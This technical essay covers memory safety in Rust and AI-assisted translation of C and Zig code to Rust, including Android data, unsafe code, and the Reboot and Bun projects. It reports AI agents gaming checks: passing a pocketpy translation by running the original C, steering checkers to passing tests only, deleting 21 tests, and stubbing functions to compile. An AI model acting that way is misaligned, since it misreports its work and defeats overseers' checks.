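Android's Rust code is younger than most of its C++, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Google assumes that an average vulnerability lasts 2.5 years before someone fixes it. At that rate, people would find about a third of the flaws in a piece of code within one year. If all of Android's Rust were only a year old, its true vulnerability density might be about three times the observed one, which would still be hundreds of times lower than the density in C++.

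Reporting practices probably make Rust look worse. Kobzol warns against comparing raw counts of CVEs, because Rust and C projects treat potential memory errors differently. If safe code could misuse a Rust library function and corrupt memory, the Rust community treats the function as faulty, even if no known program misuses it. When a C library function is just as easy to misuse, the programmer who calls it is normally blamed. Google even counted a Rust flaw that never reached the public.

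The kind of code is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Android's programming tasks weren't randomly assigned to languages and teams may have chosen Rust for cleaner, newer projects. Easier tasks could explain part of the difference in rollbacks, but probably not a difference in the hundreds in memory errors, particularly since Google also uses Rust for firmware and for programs that read untrusted files. Keen early adopters might have produced good results at first, but the rollback rate kept falling as more developers adopted Rust.

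However, Rust can't account for the whole fall in Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities was already below 70% in 2022, when Google's developers were still adding far more C++ than Rust. Java and Kotlin may explain some of the early decline, and Google suggests that its work to harden the old C and C++ code also helped.

In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences against AI-assisted vulnerability research. They rated the evidence as strong only for memory-safe languages. That rating rests on Android figures that Google collected itself over several years, and they found no study that had tested any of the defences against AI attackers. An independent count from another large codebase would strengthen the evidence more than another year of Android data.

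### Why changing only new code can be enough

It may seem odd that Android improved so much while most of its code remained in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities decay. If people find and fix a steady proportion of the remaining flaws each year, the number left in a piece of code after *t* years is

N(*t*) = N₀ e^(−*t*/τ)

where N₀ is the number at the start and τ is the average lifetime of a flaw. Google estimates that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The higher figure uses lifetimes from Android and Chromium, and gives

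e^(5/τ) = 7.4, so τ = 5 / ln 7.4 ≈ 2.5 years.

The half-life, the time it takes for half the flaws to disappear, is τ × ln 2, or about 1.7 years. The lower figure comes from a study of open-source projects and implies slower decay.

| | Android and Chromium | Open-source study |
|---|---|---|
| Density after 5 years | 7.4 times lower | 3.4 times lower |
| Average lifetime | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
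| Half-life | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |
| Density after 10 years | 55 times lower | 12 times lower |

If the first column is right, writing 1,000 new lines in Rust instead of C++ prevents about as many flaws as translating 55,000 lines that are ten years old. In Google's simulation, a codebase doubles in size every six years and its developers take ten years to move new work to safe languages. The codebase has more unsafe code at the end than at the start, but memory-safety vulnerabilities drop sharply because that code is older.

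Decay doesn't fully explain Android's results. In 2019 there were about three memory-safety vulnerabilities for each vulnerability of another kind, and in 2024 there was about one for every three. If the number of other vulnerabilities didn't change, memory-safety vulnerabilities fell tenfold in five years. Even if Android's developers had stopped writing C++ in 2019, a half-life of 1.7 years would have produced only a 7.4-fold fall. Probably either hardening of the old code made up some of the difference or other kinds of vulnerability became more common.

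### Does old code still get safer?

Google's lower figure is based on a study of open-source code, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which estimated how long 5,914 vulnerabilities had lasted in 11 projects, mostly written in C and C++, from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. The average was 1,501 days, and an exponential curve fitted 98% of the data well. The average differed greatly between projects. It was about two years in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, so a team would need to check whether Android's half-life fits its own code before applying it.

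These lifetimes describe only the flaws that people found. Suppose some flaws are beyond the reach of current tools and reviewers. The density of flaws in code of age *t* would then be

D(*t*) = A e^(−*t*/τ) + B

where A is the initial density of flaws that people can find and B is the density of those they can't. The lifetimes of known vulnerabilities can be used to estimate τ, but they reveal nothing about B. If a fifth of all flaws were beyond reach, five-year-old code would be only about 3.2 times safer than new code, instead of 7.4 times, and its density would never fall below a fifth of the original. A better tool can then bring hidden flaws to light in code of any age.

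Alexopoulos and colleagues doubted that old flaws stay hidden because nobody looks for them, since they saw no reason for people to search old code very differently from even older code. But their data contain signs of hidden flaws. Of the five longest-lasting vulnerabilities whose origin they could establish reliably, four were memory errors in the Linux kernel that had lasted about 13 years. New fuzzing methods kept finding flaws in the kernel's USB drivers long after others had fuzzed them. The average age of the flaws people fixed was also rising by about 43 days a year.

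AI has now found decades-old flaws, which suggests that B was not negligible. Lbath and colleagues counted severe flaws at least ten years old in public records. Between July and October 2026, people reported them at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of the year before. Most of this increase reflected a general rise in reports of flaws of every age, but the share of old flaws among those with a known age also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. They saw no sign that the supply was running out. However, outside the Linux kernel, the age was known for only 2 to 3% of records.

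*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cautions that a flaw's age is a poor guide to its danger. A bounds check that has been missing for years may be in code that no attacker can reach, and private exploit developers may have learned of a newly disclosed flaw long ago. Defenders who left old code alone because they expected its flaws to have decayed should still reconsider that decision for code that reads untrusted data. AI could also speed up the decay, but only if developers fix what it finds.

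There is good reason to expect that new unsafe code will keep introducing flaws. This is the case for writing new code in a memory-safe language, and it holds even if vulnerabilities don't have a short half-life. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found that both projects became less vulnerable with age, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

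AI agents now write much of the new code, and they can repeat mistakes from the old code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing code was insecure. Telling them to be careful about security reduced the problem but didn't stop it. When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project, and in 69.9% they recognised the vulnerability they had introduced.

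Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, argues that Rust suits development by AI agents. Matsakis helped design the language and is hardly neutral, but the compiler does give agents an advantage. It rejects a use-after-free in safe code however often an agent copies the pattern, though it still accepts a copied function that omits a check of the user's permissions.

### Unsafe code and calls into C

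*We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems* (Tiffany, Agvanian et al., 2026) describes Rust's central promise as the absence of undefined behaviour (operations whose results the language does not define). This rules out memory errors and data races. The compiler enforces the promise everywhere except in unsafe blocks.

An unsafe block allows a few operations that Rust otherwise forbids, such as following a raw pointer, which is a memory address that the compiler doesn't track, but it doesn't switch off all of Rust's checks. Programmers normally put these operations inside a function that other code can call safely, and the function's interface doesn't show whether it contains unsafe code. Tiffany and colleagues cite a study that found that more than half of the 500 most-used Rust packages called unsafe code, even without counting the standard library. A team that bans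 unsafe code in its own program will therefore usually still depend on unsafe code written by others.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as Android's C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but developers have found only one. Vander Stoep suggests that the low number may be explained by the checks Rust still applies inside unsafe blocks, closer review, and the practice of wrapping unsafe code so that programmers can judge its safety without studying the rest of the program. Other projects may do worse. For example, when AI was used to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust, the result contained unsafe code that had yet to be cleaned up.

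Calls into C also need unsafe code. The Rust compiler can't examine a C function, so the programmer has to describe its inputs and outputs correctly and follow its rules about memory. Even if the description is correct, a flaw in the C function can corrupt Rust data, because both languages normally share the program's memory. But these calls let a team write new features in Rust without first replacing the old code. Google has put money and engineering time into tools that make it safer to combine Rust and C++.

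Some components, such as virtual machine monitors, can't avoid raw memory. A virtual machine monitor runs several virtual machines on one computer and isolates them, so that one cloud customer can't reach another's data. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI model found a memory error in a production monitor written in a memory-safe language. The error was in an unsafe operation and let a hostile virtual machine write out of bounds, into the memory of the monitor's process on the host computer.

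An attacker could easily have used the flaw to crash the host's process. The model failed to build an exploit that took control, although Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw might be useful combined with others. They did not name the product because its developers had not yet released a fix.

The cause was that code that controls hardware has to work with raw memory addresses, not that anyone chose the language carelessly. A virtual machine monitor does this work for customers its designers must assume are hostile. Java and Python also have ways of reaching raw memory. Memory safety greatly reduces the amount of code in a monitor that needs expert review, but an attacker would look for flaws in the part that remains. That part deserves fuzzing and a sandbox around the monitor, and it may be small enough to justify a proof.

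### Flaws beneath safe code

Every ordinary Rust program relies on unsafe code in the standard library. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* counts about 7,500 unsafe functions there and another 3,000 safe functions that use unsafe code internally.

In 2021 a team at Georgia Tech presented Rudra, a tool that searches Rust packages for three patterns of error in unsafe code. Georgia Tech's *New Bugs Identified in Popular Programming Language* reports that Rudra scanned 43,000 packages in six and a half hours and found 264 new memory-safety bugs, doubling the number known in Rust. Two were in the standard library.

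Yechan Bae, who led that work, later joined Microsoft's FORGE Lab, whose AI scanning system found the standard-library flaws mentioned earlier. In November 2026 Bae traced them to three kinds of misplaced trust:

- **Trusting code not to panic.** A panic is Rust's controlled stop after an error. If it happens while unsafe code is halfway through a change, the clean-up may act on data in an inconsistent state.
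- **Trusting code that users supply.** Unsafe code may assume that a user's function gives consistent answers, for example about the length of a list, when nothing forces it to.
- **Trusting the underlying system.** Unsafe code may assume that the operating system always behaves as expected.

Rudra had already searched for the first two patterns. They appeared again five years later in some of the most closely reviewed Rust code anywhere, which suggests that knowing about a pattern doesn't prevent it. Bae thinks errors at the boundary with the operating system are now within reach of automated tools, and that Rust's demanding standard is still worth keeping. The Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services have taken a more thorough approach since November 2024, with a contest to verify the standard library by proof. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled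 Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes the contest as a crowdsourced effort that uses several verification tools.

The compiler can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested ways of using AI to find errors that don't cause an obvious crash. In one of them, the model tries to prove that a program is correct, and each point where the proof fails may be a bug. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, describes a result of this work, a five-line program written entirely in safe Rust that reads freed memory. The compiler failed to connect a borrow with a later move of the same data. Rust developers traced the error to an April 2019 compiler build.

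The bug was still open on 3 December 2026, along with about 178 similar ones. Few programmers would write such code by accident, and Anthropic does not class these bugs as vulnerabilities in the usual sense. They matter more if a library's author is hostile, because harmful code could pass as safe Rust and a search for "unsafe" would not find it.

### Relying on more than memory safety

Some systems use Rust to isolate parts of a program from one another, which can require more than the language guarantees. RedLeaf, a research operating system, lets its components share data through references that are supposed to be read-only. Its kernel is designed on the assumption that a crashed component can't have changed the shared data. But Rust has standard, memory-safe types that allow changes through such references.

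Tiffany and colleagues followed RedLeaf's restrictions and used one of these types when they wrote a scheduler, the component that chooses which task runs next. If the scheduler crashed at the wrong moment, the kernel lost track of a task and never ran it again. They confirmed similar gaps in six other systems, including one that several of them had built. Anyone who wants to contain a misaligned AI's code this way would need to check the exact property the isolation depends on, since memory safety alone may not provide it.

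Ordinary logic errors also remain. According to the Rust consultancy corrode, an audit of Rust replacements for standard Linux commands found that the largest group of flaws came from checking a file path in one step and acting on it in another. An attacker may be able to change what the path refers to between the two steps. Because of these flaws, Ubuntu 26.04 kept the old C versions of the commands that copy, move and delete files.

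Sergei G (2026), in *rust-in-peace*, used AI agents to audit popular Rust packages and some larger programs that depend on them, and confirmed 63 findings by reproducing each one. The findings included crashes, inputs that made a program extremely slow, logic errors and some memory-safety problems. By August, maintainers had resolved 33 of the reports. Several flaws were in packages two or three layers below the application that used them. A fix to such a package reaches users only after every package in between adopts it and the application's developers release a new version.

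## Translating old C code with AI and checking the result

Writing new code in Rust does not remove the flaws in existing C code. AI models can now translate tens of thousands of lines of C in a few days, often for less than $2,000, but someone still has to make the result safe and check that it behaves like the original.

### What a C program leaves unstated

C programs leave out facts that Rust requires. This C function takes two pieces of text and returns a third:

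```c
char *pick(char *a, char *b);
```

The result could be part of `a`, part of `b`, or new text that the caller must free later. C programmers put this in a comment, if anywhere. Rust needs a different declaration for each case, for example:

```rust
fn pick<'a>(a: &'a str, b: &str) -> &'a str   // returns part of a
fn pick(a: &str, b: &str) -> String           // returns new text that the caller owns
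```

The lifetime `'a` ties the result to `a`. To choose between the declarations, a translator has to read the function's body and often the code that calls it. A wrong choice may not show up until much later, when another function needs the text for longer than the declaration allows.

C can also hide what type of data a pointer points to. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a data structure with a `void *` field, which can point to data of any type. The actual type becomes clear only in a function elsewhere that searches the table the field points to.

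Aliasing, where two pointers refer to the same memory, is another obstacle. C allows it, and many programs depend on it. For example, a function that moves items along a list may receive one pointer to where it reads and another to where it writes, both in the same list. Rust's borrowing rules forbid this, so the translator has to change the design, perhaps by passing the list once with two positions.

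When C code has undefined behaviour, such as writing past the end of an array, there is no correct behaviour for a translator to reproduce. A post on kirancodes.me calls the whole problem of translating C to Rust "fundamentally ill-formed". In practice, developers try to match the C program wherever its behaviour is defined and rely on Rust to fail safely elsewhere.

### Why rule-based translators produce unsafe Rust

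Immunant's C2Rust translates C into Rust by fixed syntactic rules. Rust has raw pointers that behave like C's, so the tool can translate each pointer without working out what owns the memory. If a C function receives a list as a pointer, `list[n] = x` becomes something like `*list.offset(n as isize) = x` inside an unsafe function. The compiler adds no bounds check, so an attacker who controls `n` can still write past the end of the list.

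In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used C2Rust to translate six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language) from C to Rust. The output passed every test for four of the six, so it was mostly faithful, but it was 2.5 to 4.5 times as long as the original, which makes it hard to maintain. An interpreter for awk, a text-processing language, grew from 6,332 lines of C to 28,215 lines of Rust with 2,327 raw-pointer declarations.

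Other tools try to clean up this output. Crown analyses which part of a program owns each piece of memory and replaces raw pointers with safe references where it can. On the same six programs, it removed between 18% and 46% of the raw-pointer declarations, although Wang and colleagues had to switch off part of its analysis to run it. They cite earlier research that found aliasing in real C programs limits how much safety this approach can recover.

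### Working through a translation

Language models can infer much of the missing information from names, comments and the way a program uses its data, but in early 2025 they still did this poorly. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) reports results from CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects with hand-written Rust interfaces and tests. OpenAI's o1 model completed 15% of the tasks in one attempt and 37% when it could repair its mistakes. Much of its code failed to compile because of incorrect lifetimes or types.

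Later tools use better models within a fixed procedure. Arvinte and Cornelius built IDEAS at Intel for TRACTOR, DARPA's programme for translating C to Rust. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents Rustine. Wang and colleagues built Reboot for interpreters. The three tools share most of their steps.

The work starts with a decision about how each recurring pattern in the old code should look in Rust. Rustine makes part of this change while the program is still in C, because the old tests can then confirm that nothing broke. C programmers often step through a list by moving a pointer:

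```c
sum += *w++ * x;       /* read the value at w, then move w along */
```

Rustine rewrites this with a fixed starting point and a counter:

```c
sum += w[w_idx] * x;
w_idx += 1;
```

A model can translate the second version into ordinary Rust indexing, which comes with a bounds check.

Next, IDEAS divides the program into functions, data structures and global variables. It translates them one at a time, starting each only when everything it relies on already exists in Rust. If several parts refer to one another in a circle, IDEAS translates them together. Ordinary software selects the code to include in each request to the model. For the `void *` field, it included the function that reveals the type, and the model then chose the right type in all ten attempts.

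Reboot divides programs by feature because a feature such as exception handling in an interpreter involves code in many files. To translate mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C, its agents first removed features in stages until the program could do little more than print text. They translated that small program and then restored the features one stage at a time, testing a complete interpreter at every stage. The finished translation passed 84% of the official JavaScript conformance tests that the C version passes. When Wang and colleagues had the agents translate mujs in one piece, that translation passed 36%.

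The compiler's error messages then show what still needs fixing. IDEAS puts `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of every Rust file, which makes the compiler reject any unsafe block, and prompts the model to try again until the code compiles. But compiling is a weak test of behaviour, because a stub (a function that does nothing) also compiles.

The old tests are a better check, if they can run. Many C tests call C functions directly, so IDEAS generates thin wrappers that let the remaining C code call each translated part. It can then test the half-translated program. The wrappers need unsafe code because they handle C's pointers. Where a project has few tests, a model can write some. Arvinte and Cornelius used Claude Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 small C libraries. The tests exercised an average of 88% of each library's branches, at an average cost of $13.20. They guided the translation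 as well as tests written by experts did.

Tests only cover situations that somebody thought of. Differential fuzzing runs the old and new versions on the same generated inputs and reports every difference. The setup needs care because it can hide a bug. Runtime Verification used the method on a Linux kernel parser with a known vulnerability. The parser counted items one way when reserving memory and another way when writing to it. The engineers kept the counting step in the extracted C code. If they had instead supplied a large enough block of memory, the flaw could not have occurred in either version, and the comparison would not have revealed it.

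Someone has to judge whether each difference is a mistake in the translation or a flaw in the C that the Rust version doesn't share. Fuzzing is also less suited to concurrent programs, which do several things at once, because their results can depend on timing. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool under development that is meant to formally prove that concurrent C code and its Rust translation behave the same way.

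The last job is to reduce the unsafe code, which can contain flaws like those Bae described in the standard library. A translated library has to keep its unsafe wrappers as long as C programs call it.

### How well the results hold up

The evaluation team for TRACTOR, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assembles batteries of C projects for the programme's tools. The second battery contains 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, chosen because they use risky features such as `void *` pointers and manual memory management. Arvinte and Cornelius ran IDEAS on it with two models, with and without test results to guide the translation:

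| Model | Test results available while translating | Tests passed | Projects that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 87.8% | 63 of 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 92.1% | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 99.0% | 73 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 99.4% | 75 of 80 |

This is much better than the 37% of early 2025, even allowing for the different test set, and stronger models have appeared since. However, the programs are small, and some have only one test. The tests also check only behaviour that C defines.

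Arvinte and Cornelius translated a much larger codebase, about 112,000 lines of C from libgit2, a library for the Git version-control system. They deliberately did not use its tests, because they wanted to find out how hard the result would be to repair. The translation compiled and contained no unsafe blocks. Its help command worked, but `git blame`, which reports who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately.

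One cause was that the translated code compared two references by address instead of by content, so the comparison always returned false. Rust's compiler accepts this because comparing addresses is memory-safe. The model had also left several file operations as stubs. A developer working with an AI assistant fixed these problems in eight hours, for about $6.50 in model use. A benchmark script then ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own source code. These results are encouraging, but they cover only part of what libgit2 does.

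Dehghan and colleagues tested Rustine on 23 C programs of up to 13,200 lines. Every translation compiled, and together they passed 87% of about 1.2 million assertions, the individual checks within tests. When a translation failed some assertions, a developer needed 4.5 hours on average to complete it.

Reboot's results show how far a good score on the available tests can mislead. All six of its translations passed every test that the agents could see. Wang and colleagues had also written separate tests and kept them hidden:

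| Interpreter | Lines of C | Model cost | Cost per line | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | $714 | 11.3¢ | 100% | 78.8% |
| GNU bc | 7,525 | $463 | 6.2¢ | 100% | 78.6% |
| wren | 8,325 | $950 | 11.4¢ | 100% | 91.8% |
| picoc | 8,486 | $971 | 11.4¢ | 100% | 69.5% |
| mujs | 17,090 | $958 | 5.6¢ | 100% | 74.8% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | $1,782 | 7.7¢ | 100% | 61.6% |

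A user who replaced pocketpy because of its perfect score would soon have had problems, even though the visible tests exercised 74% to 88% of the lines in the C programs. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a current model would probably do better.

The security results were better than the functional ones. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated that version into Rust. Fourteen were gone in the Rust program, and another four caused a crash or similar failure instead of corrupting memory as in C. The remaining two let an attacker crash the program through excessive recursion, which Rust doesn't prevent. The model may have seen the published fixes in its training data, which could partly explain these results.

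Agents sometimes passed checks without doing the work. In one attempt to translate pocketpy without the staged approach, the agent wrote a program that simply ran the original C version. In the next attempt, the agent in charge told the checking agents to examine only the tests that already passed. During the mujs translation, a checking agent deleted 21 tests. These cases are a good reason to store the tests where the agents can't change them and to keep some hidden. Even hidden tests would probably miss a flaw that a misaligned model planted on purpose.

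### Google's GIF decoder

Image and video decoders are good candidates for translation because they read files from untrusted sources. *Porting C to Rust for a Fast and Safe AV1 Media Decoder* (Crane, 2024) describes Immunant's work on porting a video decoder. In 2026, Google engineers used the company's Gemini model to translate giflib, a C library of about 3,000 lines that reads and writes GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents this as a way to rewrite other C and C++ libraries that the company's software depends on.

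*谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that the engineers kept the names and interfaces of the C functions so that existing programs could use the new library unchanged. Gemini's first version had ownership and lifetime errors, particularly where Rust and C exchange data, and people had to correct them. The team then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both libraries and checked that the images matched bit for bit. It also ran 200 million rounds of differential fuzzing over six days.

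The fuzzing found two flaws in the C code, a mishandled case in decompression and an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch to giflib had introduced. Outside researchers later reported the second flaw independently, and NVD's *CVE-2026-26740* describes it as a buffer overflow that lets a remote attacker cause a denial of service. By then Google had already switched its production systems to the Rust version, so the flaw didn't affect them.

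This is stronger evidence than most translations have, because Google had about 10,000 real files for every line of C and the volunteers who maintain a typical library have nothing comparable. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new library was as fast as the old one but that AI translations still need human oversight.

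Google also removed the sandbox where it had decoded GIFs, which cut the longest delays. That seems riskier than the translation itself, because the sandbox would also have limited the damage from mistakes in the unsafe code at the boundary with C.

### Bun: half a million lines in eleven days

A far larger project translated Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, from Zig to Rust. Zig is newer than C but also leaves memory management to the programmer. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. The fullest account of the translation is *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who publishes as jarred (2026). Sumner is an interested party, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

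Bun kept having use-after-free errors and memory leaks. Many arose where JavaScript's garbage collector interacted with memory that the Zig code managed by hand. Sumner's team considered stricter coding rules but wasn't enthusiastic, because people would have had to enforce them in review. Sumner estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime.

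Sumner chose a mechanical port, so the Rust would look like transcribed Zig and the team could tidy it up later. Preparation included three hours of discussion with the model to produce a guide matching Zig patterns to Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long the contents of every field in every data structure had to stay valid, and recorded the answers in a table for other agents. A trial on three files came before the full run on all 1,448.

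At the peak, about 64 agents worked in parallel, in four groups of 16 that each had a separate copy of the code. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others checked it for errors, and a fourth corrected it. All the agents together wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute.

In the first attempts, agents sharing a copy of the code ran version-control commands that undid one another's work. When Sumner asked them to make everything compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with stubs, and others wrote long comments to justify doubtful workarounds. Sumner left the code to the agents and changed their instructions. For example, the reviewing agents were told to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

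Sumner also split the program into about 100 packages. Untangling the links between them exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed package by package. Bun's tests helped the team greatly because they were written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, and could run on the new version without translation. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. The team merged the new code on 14 May 2026, eleven days after starting, once every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows. The run on each platform included over a million checks.

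The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. At Anthropic's list prices, using the model up to the merge would have cost about $165,000.

#### A regression the tests missed

The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and then broke. The team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A simplified version of one is:

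```zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);        // Zig: always runs
```

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);   // Rust: only in debug builds
```

An assertion checks something that ought to be true. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates what is inside the brackets. Rust leaves `debug_assert!` out of the release build, along with everything in its brackets. Here the brackets also contained code that added a file to the list Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer edits it, so the feature worked in debug builds but failed in some cases for users.

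Another regression shows the benefit of bounds checks. The port left a placeholder in one setting, so real projects had more file names than Bun could store. This also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The Rust version stopped with an error. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version ran without bounds checks and would have written past the end of the list.

The new code uses the keyword `unsafe` about 13,000 times, covering some 27,000 of its 780,000 lines. That is close to the share in Android's Rust, but Android's programmers chose each unsafe block individually, while many of Bun's are left over from Zig. Most of Bun's unsafe blocks (78%) contain only one line, which typically handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. Refactoring will remove some but not all of them, because Bun relies on a JavaScript engine written in C++.

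#### The critics' case

The best-known critic, Andrew Kelley, created Zig, so he also has an obvious interest. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be enough to justify a million lines of code that no human had properly reviewed. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, but nobody could have read all of it closely in eleven days.

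Kelley is right that the tests couldn't show that the two versions behave the same, since they missed 19 regressions. The objection is weaker for memory errors in safe code, because the evidence there comes from the compiler rather than the tests, but it still applies to the 13,000 unsafe places.

Kelley also argues that Bun's bugs came from hasty engineering and that the team could have fixed them in Zig, as the developers of the TigerBeetle database did with theirs. This argument is persuasive for some of the improvements Sumner reports, such as a smaller program and a 2% to 5% gain in speed, because they came partly from techniques that Zig also supports. It is weaker for memory leaks, because Rust automatically frees memory in error-handling code where programmers had forgotten to. In one test, the Zig version's memory use grew to 6.7 gigabytes after 2,000 builds of the same project,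 while the Rust version's levelled off at about 0.6 gigabytes.

The two sides also contradict each other about whether the team fuzzed the Zig version. jarred writes in the post that the team fuzzed it around the clock, but Kelley writes that the team said in calls that it did no fuzzing. Even so, Kelley admits having doubted that the technology could manage such a translation.

#### From merge to release

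Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since a release on 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. On 8 July, Bun 1.4.0, the first version in Rust, was available only as a test release, and 1.3.14 was the last version in Zig. By then the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review and started continuous fuzzing, which ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. At the end of October, Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) listed Bun, Ubuntu, GitHub and Cloudflare among the projects that had replaced working code with Rust.

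The same article reports that Ubuntu's Rust versions of the standard Linux commands drew 44 security advisories, none of them for memory errors. Ubuntu had delayed the Rust versions of three commands because of file-path flaws, but it switched to them in version 26.10.

### What a line of translated code costs

Bun's $165,000 divided by 535,496 lines comes to about $0.31 a line. At that rate, 100 million lines would cost about $31 million. Other translations were cheaper:

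| Translation | Lines | Model cost | Cost per line | 100 million lines at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 | $165,000 | $0.31 | $31 million |
| zopfli, a compression library | 2,937 | about $800 | $0.27 | $27 million |
| Reboot's six interpreters | 71,029 | $5,837 | $0.08 | $8 million |
| libgit2, before repair | about 112,000 | about $2,530 | $0.02 | $2 million |

The zopfli figure is from an earlier tool called Syzygy, which Dehghan and colleagues cite as an example of high cost. Their own tool, Rustine, cost an average of $0.48 per project because an inexpensive model did most of the work. The prices differ mainly because they include different amounts of checking. Bun's price includes reviewing the code repeatedly and fixing every failing test, while the libgit2 figure is for code that compiled but mostly hadn't been run.

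Even the highest figure excludes Sumner's time, the tests that Bun's developers had written over several years, and all the team's work after the merge. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that another team would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. The engineer and the tests are much harder to buy than model use.

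Smith (2026), in *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's move of its Messages API, which lets other programs use its models, from Python to Rust. The new version was much faster, but proving that the code worked was harder than generating it.

The number of mistakes also grows with the number of lines. At Bun's rate, translating 100 million lines would introduce about 3,500 known regressions and leave five million lines in unsafe blocks. Bun's team was available to fix its regressions within weeks. But when thousands of programs use a library, a small change in its behaviour can break software whose developers don't know the library has changed.

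Somebody also has to maintain the new code. Suppose one engineer costs $200,000 a year and can maintain 500,000 lines. If the original maintainers didn't want the Rust versions, 100 million lines would need 200 engineers and $40 million a year, which is more than the cost of the translation. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the total cost depends more on whether maintainers adopt the new code than on the price of AI models.

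### Plans for translating code on a national or company scale

In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose a programme for the United States in which a new organisation with a budget of $100 million would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust. It would focus on widely used libraries that have few resources and a history of severe vulnerabilities.

The budget comes to $1 a line. If model use cost as much per line as it did for Bun, $0.69 would remain for everything else. For a library of Bun's size, that is about $370,000, or a little over two years of an engineer's time at $165,000 a year, a figure Gergely compares to a typical salary. This could be enough for a library with good tests and a cooperative maintainer. But libraries with few resources are the most likely to lack both, so the programme would often have to write tests and find maintainers first.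 Intel's cheap test generation might help with the tests, though Arvinte and Cornelius tried it only on projects of up to 3,500 lines.

In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, wrote in a LinkedIn recruitment post that he wanted to eliminate every line of C and C++ from the company by 2030, with a target rate of one million lines per engineer per month. Many readers took this as a plan to rewrite Windows with AI. Hunt then clarified that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI, and that his team's work was a research project on tools for translating code between languages. The 2030 date is therefore his goal and not company policy.

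The rate itself no longer looks fanciful, since Bun's translation ran at about 1.5 million lines a month with one engineer in charge, although that counts only the eleven days before the merge. An operating system would be much harder to check. Rosario Mastrogiacomo, a strategy executive at Sphere Technology Solutions, told ReversingLabs that AI is good at producing code that compiles but doesn't automatically know what "correct" means in part of a production operating system. Other programs depend on undocumented details of its timing, error handling and memory use, and tests can check only the details that people have noticed.

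Some C code can't be translated into safe Rust. Arvinte and Cornelius give the example of firmware, the software built into devices, which has to control hardware directly. There is no Rust compiler for some of the simplest devices.

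## Protecting C and C++ code that will not be rewritten

C and C++ code that nobody rewrites will stay in use for years, but its owners can make its memory errors harder to exploit. They can recompile the code with extra checks, run it on a processor that checks memory accesses, or confine it so that an attacker who takes it over gains little. With either kind of check, an attack that would have taken over the program usually crashes it instead.

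### Checks that a compiler or library can add

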